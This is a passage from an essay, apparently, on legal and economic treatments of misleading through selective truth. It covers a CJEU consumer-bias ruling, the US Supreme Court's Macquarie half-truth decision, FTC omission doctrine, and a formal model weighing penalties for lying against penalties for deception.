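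The Court of Justice kept the average consumer as the standard but accepted that biases may impair her decisions. The Spanish text of the judgment, quoted in RDMF's *Sinopsis 9 de diciembre* (2024), requires proof that in the particular circumstances the practice could materially alter the behaviour of a normally informed and reasonably attentive person, so a risk of bias alone isn't enough to make a practice unfair. According to IPPT's summary *CJEU* (2025), the court held that offering the loan and insurance together isn't always unfair, even without a cooling-off period. An authority may require such a period once it has established that a practice is unfair, unless a less restrictive measure would work equally well.

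Although the case concerned aggressive selling, the same average-consumer test applies to misleading practices. An authority might now try to prove a bias such as selection neglect. But if the average consumer mostly adjusts for selection, as the average student in the urn experiment did, the practice may not change her decision. It may still change the decisions of consumers who take the evidence at face value.

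Luzak (2025), in *European “consumer” notion*, found it reassuring that the court would not prohibit a practice that misleads only "a very credulous or naïve consumer". Credulous people scattered through a general audience therefore have weaker protection than an identifiable group whose credulity the trader could foresee. Hinrichs and De Hert call the ruling a very cautious adaptation and expect national courts to disagree about how much proof of bias is enough.

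European law recognises that selection and emphasis can mislead. A practice may be unfair if the trader omits material information, particularly in technical markets where customers can't work out the details themselves. In an earlier case about the broadcaster Canal Digital, the court accepted that traders may mislead by overemphasising some facts, even if they state all the required ones.

### Half-truths and silence

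In April 2024, the US Supreme Court unanimously distinguished half-truths from pure omissions in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners*. A Macquarie subsidiary stored large amounts of a high-sulphur fuel oil. A United Nations agency had adopted a rule restricting sulphur in shipping fuel from 2020, but Macquarie didn't discuss the rule in its offering documents. When it later announced that customers had booked less storage, its share price dropped sharply, and the investor Moab Partners sued.

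Moab relied on a securities rule, Rule 10b-5(b), which forbids false statements of material fact and the omission of facts needed to keep other statements from misleading. The court held that a pure omission doesn't break this rule. It gave the example of a child who has eaten a whole cake. Telling his parents that he had dessert would be a half-truth, while saying nothing would be a pure omission.

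Regulations require companies to disclose known trends that may affect their business, so Moab argued that investors who hear of none will conclude that there are none. Carson's tax client reasoned the same way when her adviser mentioned no exemption. The court replied that the rule against fraud applies to statements, and that accepting Moab's argument would turn it into a general duty to disclose. Other securities laws can still penalise a company for leaving out information it had a duty to give.

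The decision therefore limits one legal claim, but doesn't rule out that silence can give someone a false belief. If the same rule applied to an estate agent, his silence about the neighbours would look like a pure omission, while presenting the four warm letters as "what our tenants say" would look more like a half-truth.

The FTC treats silence more broadly, because it considers what the whole transaction leads people to expect. It found that a dealer who sells a nearly new car close to list price may mislead buyers by not disclosing that the car was put to hard use, since buyers will assume that it wasn't. But the FTC doesn't consider an omission deceptive just because the missing information would have been useful. It dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft goods sold in Alaska because its lawyers hadn't shown that buyers assumed Alaskans had made them.

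### Should penalties fall on falsehood or on misleading?

A legal system could punish speakers for saying false things, for leaving people with false beliefs, or for both. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, model these as separate costs. Their speaker knows something about the true state θ and wants the listener's estimate of it to be as high as possible. He chooses a report r to maximise

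P(r) − (c/2)(r − s − x)² − (e/2)(P(r) − E(θ | s))²

P(r) is the listener's estimate of θ after hearing the report r, s is the speaker's private information, and E(θ | s) is the speaker's best estimate of θ. The literally correct report is s + x, where x is a random gap between the speaker's information and the literal way to report it in the available language. For example, s might be a job applicant's ability and s + x her grades. The lying cost c penalises departures from the literally correct report, and the deception cost e penalises any difference between the listener's estimate and the speaker's.

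A higher lying cost makes the applicant stick more closely to her grades, even where they are misleading. If the deception cost rises instead, she corrects for what is misleading in them, so her report reveals more about her ability. But she also exaggerates more, because the listener takes a more informative report more seriously and she gains more by inflating it.

Suppose the true state and the language gap each have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and the speaker knows the state exactly. If the listener hears nothing, her average squared error is 1.

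| Lying cost c | Deception cost e | Average exaggeration | Listener's average squared error | Speaker's expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9.10 | 0.01 | 4.18 |

When the penalty for lying is very small, reports reveal almost everything, but speakers exaggerate enormously and incur enormous penalties. To get nearly full information with penalties speakers can bear, Bertomeu and Cheynel recommend a high penalty for deception and some tolerance for literal falsehood. They also consider an extra penalty for reports that are both false and misleading, which softens the punishment for a lie that deceives nobody. In the limit, a suitable combination of all three penalties can produce full information while the speaker incurs almost no penalty.

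These conclusions assume an informed listener, who knows how much the speaker exaggerates and subtracts it. If a few listeners instead took every report literally, and were too rare to affect what speakers say, their average squared error would be 0.42 with a lying cost of 1 and a deception cost of 10, which is much better than hearing nothing. With the smallest lying cost in the table, it would be 20.9. A penalty for literal falsehood therefore protects these listeners, whom the model leaves out, and tolerating exaggeration is safe only within limits.

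A speaker who selects among true statements incurs no penalty for lying. To deter him, the law has to penalise misleading. A court then has to estimate what the listener believed, because comparing the speaker's words with the facts would show only that they were true. A penalty for misleading could also fall on an honest speaker because, as Bertomeu and Cheynel note, a literally true message can mislead someone who expects exaggeration.

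### Judging the speaker instead

We could avoid some of these problems by asking how the speaker selected his evidence, or why. Under this approach, the speaker who always shows his best ball acts wrongly whoever is listening, and the honest speaker does nothing wrong even when a suspicious listener draws the wrong conclusion. Ward and colleagues' definition partly follows this approach, since it requires the speaker to intend the listener's decision, but it also requires the listener to have a false belief.

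Selection isn't wrong in itself, however. A speaker who knows the colour and shows an A from a red urn and a D from a yellow one is highly selective but helpful. To tell whether his choice depends on the truth or on the conclusion he prefers, we should ask whether he would have shown the same ball had the urn been the other colour. Even one-sided selection can be useful to an informed listener, who learns more from the best of four balls than from a single random one. Condemning all one-sided selection would rule out some policies that leave every informed listener better off on average.

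Intention is harder to establish than the selection rule. No one can tell from a single A why the speaker showed it, but an investigator who sees everything the speaker could have shown may be able to rule out an innocent explanation. If the agent had picked four of his twenty letters at random, the chance of getting exactly the four warm ones would have been 1 in 4,845. This shows that he didn't pick at random, but he still might not have meant to mislead anyone, because he might have taken the top four from a folder that a colleague had sorted.

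The customer ends up with the same false belief whether the agent meant to mislead her or was careless. If only intention counted, she would have no complaint against the careless agent, and agents would have a reason to avoid checking how their letters were chosen. An agency could let software pick whichever letters had led to the most lettings, without anyone intending to hide the bad ones. Intention seems more relevant to how severely we should blame or punish the agent than to whether he should correct the impression he gave.

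Responsibility should also depend on who could have prevented the mistake. The agent can easily say that he has twenty letters, while the customer can only guess how many there are. Saying so may not be enough, because listeners in the urn experiment knew how many balls the speaker had and still trusted the best ones too much. If the agent knows that people make this error and keeps relying on it, he is partly responsible for the customer's mistake.

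The honest speaker can do much less about a listener who suspects him without reason. He could tell her that he picked the ball at random, but she might not believe that either. If he were held responsible for her mistake, he would be safest staying silent, and trusting listeners would then learn nothing from him.
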